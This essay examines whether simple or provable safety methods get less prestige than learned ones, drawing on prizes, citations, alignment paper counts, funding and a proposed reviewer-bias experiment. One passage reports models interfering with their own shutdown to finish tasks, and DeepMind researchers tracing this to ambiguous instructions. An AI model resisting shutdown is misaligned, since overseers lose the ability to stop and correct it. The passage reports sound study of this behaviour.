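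Some people who prevented harm with simple rules did become famous. The doctor Peter Pronovost promoted a five-step checklist for placing a tube in a large vein. The steps included washing hands and disinfecting the patient's skin. In a study of intensive care units in Michigan, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. In 2008 Pronovost won a MacArthur Fellowship, one of the best-known awards for original work in the United States.

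His rule was at least as simple as any in this field, and much of it was common knowledge. He added a way of getting hospitals to follow it and a count of infections before and after. The team behind Auto GCAS, who can identify pilots whose lives the system saved, also won a major prize, although decades after the research began. Formal guarantees have earned recognition too. The seL4 microkernel received the 2022 Software System Award from the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists.

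These prizes show that simple or provable safety work sometimes gets credit, but not how often, because people remember the winners. A fair estimate would start with a list of rules that prevented similar amounts of harm and then check whose creators received awards. Nobody seems to have done this.

### What citations can show

Citations are easier to count than prizes, but raw totals are misleading. Suppose a paper on a safety rule has 400 citations in a field that publishes 2,000 papers a year, and a paper on a learned method has 4,000 in a field that publishes 40,000. The learned-method paper has ten times as many citations, but the safety-rule paper has twice as many relative to the size of its field. A fair comparison would also use papers from the same year and citation counts from a single database, since databases count different kinds of publications.

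Even a careful citation count would miss much of a rule's influence. An engineer who turns on bounds checks does not write a paper about it. A regulator may put a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) into a standard that carmakers follow for decades, and the count would not change. A paper that attacks RSS also adds as much to the count as one that builds on it.

Google Scholar lists thousands of citations for the best-known papers on control barrier functions, and far fewer for Sha's 2001 article on the Simplex architecture. Both methods come with a proof, so researchers do not ignore guarantees. Barrier functions are probably cited more because finding one for a new machine is often hard enough to merit a new paper.

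The most cited paper of the century also counts against a general prejudice. In 2025 the journal *Nature* gave that place to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by He and colleagues. Its main idea is to add a layer's input x to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here F is whatever the layer would normally calculate. If the layer has nothing useful to add, it can learn to make F zero and pass x on unchanged, which makes very deep networks easier to train. This is one of the simplest ideas in machine learning, but it improved the performance of learned systems, and thousands of researchers could use it in their own networks. A braking rule has neither advantage, so the paper's success does not show that researchers would value a simple safety rule as highly.

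### Reasons other than prestige

If simple safety rules do get less attention, people may have reasons that have nothing to do with looking down on them.

The first paper on a simple rule may leave little for others to publish. Rogers and Augenstein list room for further work among the factors other than merit that determine a paper's impact. Their examples are word2vec and BERT, two learned systems that turn text into numbers and that other researchers could modify in small steps. The formula for a safe following distance has only a few terms. Researchers can study how to choose the braking rates, but a doctoral student who needs three papers may find more to do in learned driving.

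This incentive could lead researchers to neglect the rule even if they all admired it. It may also lead them to the right problems. AEB, for example, prevents few crashes with pedestrians, partly because a car must first recognise them. Research on learned perception could therefore save more lives than another paper on braking, and having many more papers on perception would not be evidence that researchers had chosen the wrong problems.

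Researchers may also expect learned methods to handle more situations than hand-written rules can. For example, nobody has a short rule that recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. In driving benchmarks, learned planners scored far below a hand-written one in 2023 but nearly matched it within two years, so researchers had some reason to pursue them.

Companies also weigh cost and legal responsibility. Google's engineers delayed bounds checks because they believed the checks would slow down live services, not because they found them unimpressive. Carmakers oppose parts of the US braking standard because of cost and false alarms. People often blame the driver when a car does not brake and hits someone, but they may blame the manufacturer if the car brakes for a shadow and causes a crash. A company could therefore hesitate over a rule that would prevent many more crashes than it caused.

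Cost and liability can explain late adoption but not bad reviews, because reviewers neither pay for safety equipment nor are liable for accidents. Two other explanations, low prestige and little room for further work, are harder to tell apart. If reviewers look down on simple methods, the first paper on one should get low scores, whereas if simple methods leave little further work to do, the first paper should do well but few others should follow. The LazyReview data fit the lack of further work slightly better, because the "too simple" objection seems to be uncommon, though reviewers may hold it without writing it down.

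### Where alignment researchers put their effort

Paper counts give a rough idea of priorities in AI alignment. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into categories. "Safety by design", the category closest to guaranteed safe AI, had few or no papers. Most of the work was on learned methods, such as better training from human feedback, or on interpreting models.

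This is some evidence that companies neglect guarantees. But the count is more than two years old and leaves out universities, non-profit groups and government programmes, where researchers interested in proofs may be more likely to work. It also gives a short note the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year.

Funding gives a different impression, because at least one funder was willing to back guarantees on a large scale. ARIA, the British research agency, set aside £59 million for guarantees alone. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest private funders of AI safety, invited proposals for about $40 million of grants across 21 areas of technical research. At exchange rates at the time, ARIA's budget for one approach was nearly twice the planned total for all 21. The sums cover different periods, and ARIA planned to spend its money over several years, so the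 ratio does not describe a typical year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and invited work from mathematical fields such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. Work with proofs may therefore attract generous public money even if it is rare in company papers. AI companies do not publish what they spend on each kind of safety research, so the largest sums are unknown.

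Simple safeguards are the hardest to count because nobody uses them as a category. A linear probe, for instance, could count as a simple safeguard or as an interpretive method. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers, of which 10 are on proofs, 10 on limiting what AI agents can access, 30 on linear probes and 50 on other learned or interpretive methods. Either 10 or 40 of those papers would be about simple safeguards, depending on how the probes are classified.

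| | Probes filed under interpretive methods | Probes filed under simple safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | 10% | 10% |
| Simple safeguards | 10% | 40% |
| Learned or interpretive methods | 80% | 50% |

Someone could use the same 100 papers to argue that the field ignores simple safeguards or that it devotes two fifths of its effort to them, depending on which methods count as simple. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 research areas is ambiguous in the same way, because one area, monitoring a model's activations, includes probes.

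Paper counts also leave out engineering, such as OpenAI's work on isolating its models during training. A lack of papers on isolation could mean that researchers undervalue it, or that security engineers do it as part of their job.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Such ratings can help a funder choose topics, but they do not show whether specialists prefer complicated methods within a topic. Someone who rates "detecting deception" highly may have in mind a probe, an autoencoder or simply reading the model's answers.

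A low rating for rules might also reflect a serious argument against them, rather than a dismissal of them for being simple. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that governments have written tax law for thousands of years and people still find loopholes. He expects a system more intelligent than the people who wrote its rules to find loopholes too. His argument is strongest against a long list of rules about behaviour, and weaker against a rule such as "this computer has no network connection", which leaves less room for interpretation.

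### The DeepMind team's change of approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is the clearest statement in favour of simple methods from a leading alignment group. In it, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain that they have moved away from seeking a near-complete understanding of models. They now start from a concrete problem that matters for safety and choose a task on which they can measure progress. They try the simplest method that might work and use a more complicated one only if it fails.

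An earlier investigation by members of the team shows how this works. Another research group had reported that some models, when told they were about to be shut down, interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish their tasks, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not need tools for looking inside the model to investigate this. They read what Google's model Gemini wrote as it reasoned about the task, and it seemed confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

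Researchers who had started with a sparse autoencoder might have spent months looking for a "self-preservation" feature. The simple method also tested the explanation directly, because changing one sentence in the instructions changed the behaviour. The method would have been less useful if the model's written reasoning had not shown its real reasons.

The change of approach is some evidence that researchers give simple methods too little credit, since a well-known team concluded, partly from its disappointing results with autoencoders, that it had put too much effort into sophisticated tools. But the team published those results and changed course within a year, and other researchers took the argument seriously. That is hard to reconcile with a field that refuses to give simple methods credit. The team might also have been right to try autoencoders first, because nobody could know that they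 would perform worse than linear probes until someone had built good autoencoders.

The simple methods that the team favours, such as prompts, probes and reading a model's reasoning, are mostly tools for investigation. They offer no guarantee and are not especially cautious. The team's argument offers little support for more work on provable limits for AI agents. The team advises researchers to choose whatever works on a measured task, whereas a proof is useful mainly in cases that no test includes.

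### How to measure the bias

No published study appears to have measured whether researchers give simple safety methods less credit than complicated ones with the same results. Researchers could adapt Eriksson's experiment to measure this.

To test whether reviewers prefer complexity, experimenters would ask researchers with reviewing experience to read summaries of two safety methods, such as two monitors for an AI agent. One method would be a short rule and the other a learned system with many parts. Both summaries would report the same number of prevented attacks, false alarms and failures under new conditions. The experimenters would swap the results between the methods at random for each reviewer, so that a preference for one set of figures could not be mistaken for a preference for complexity. Reviewers would score soundness and excitement separately, as they did at ACL 2023, and divide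 a fixed grant between the teams behind the two methods.

The number of reviewers depends on how small a bias the study should detect. In Eriksson's data, the difference between one person's two ratings had a standard deviation σ of 21 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ points at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

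reviewers. A bias as large as the 4.7 points in Eriksson's experiment would require about 160. A bias of two points would require about 860, which is more than most experiments on reviewing can recruit but only a fraction of the 4,490 people who reviewed for ACL 2023. By the same formula, Eriksson's group of 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology would often have missed an effect of less than about six points.

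Reviewers who give a simple and a complicated method equal scores may still be undervaluing the simple one. If both methods prevent the same harm under the same range of conditions, the simpler one usually costs less to run and is easier to check, so a fair reviewer should prefer it. Reviewers might still favour the complicated method because they expect it to improve or to lead to more research. The study should measure both expectations and test whether the difference in scores remains among reviewers who expect the same from each method.

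A second version could vary the guarantee instead. Half the reviewers would read that the short rule came with a proof under listed assumptions, and the other half that it had only passed tests. This would separate how much researchers value proofs from what they think of simplicity, which existing complaints about alignment research tend to mix.

Volunteers who suspect the purpose of the experiment may judge more fairly than usual, so the experimenters would also need data from real decisions, such as pairs of published and rejected papers with similar measured benefits. But real reviewing is noisy. Rogers and Augenstein cite an experiment in which a machine learning conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which often disagreed. They also mention ELMo, a learned language system that got low scores at one conference and won an award at the next. A few examples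 of rejected simple papers are therefore weak evidence, and a study of real decisions would need hundreds of pairs.

Conferences already hold most of the necessary records. Rogers and Augenstein say the obstacle is that each NLP conference has new organisers who change several rules at once and rarely check which changes helped. They add that reviewers seldom accept research on reviewing as part of the field, so a study of this kind is hard to publish.
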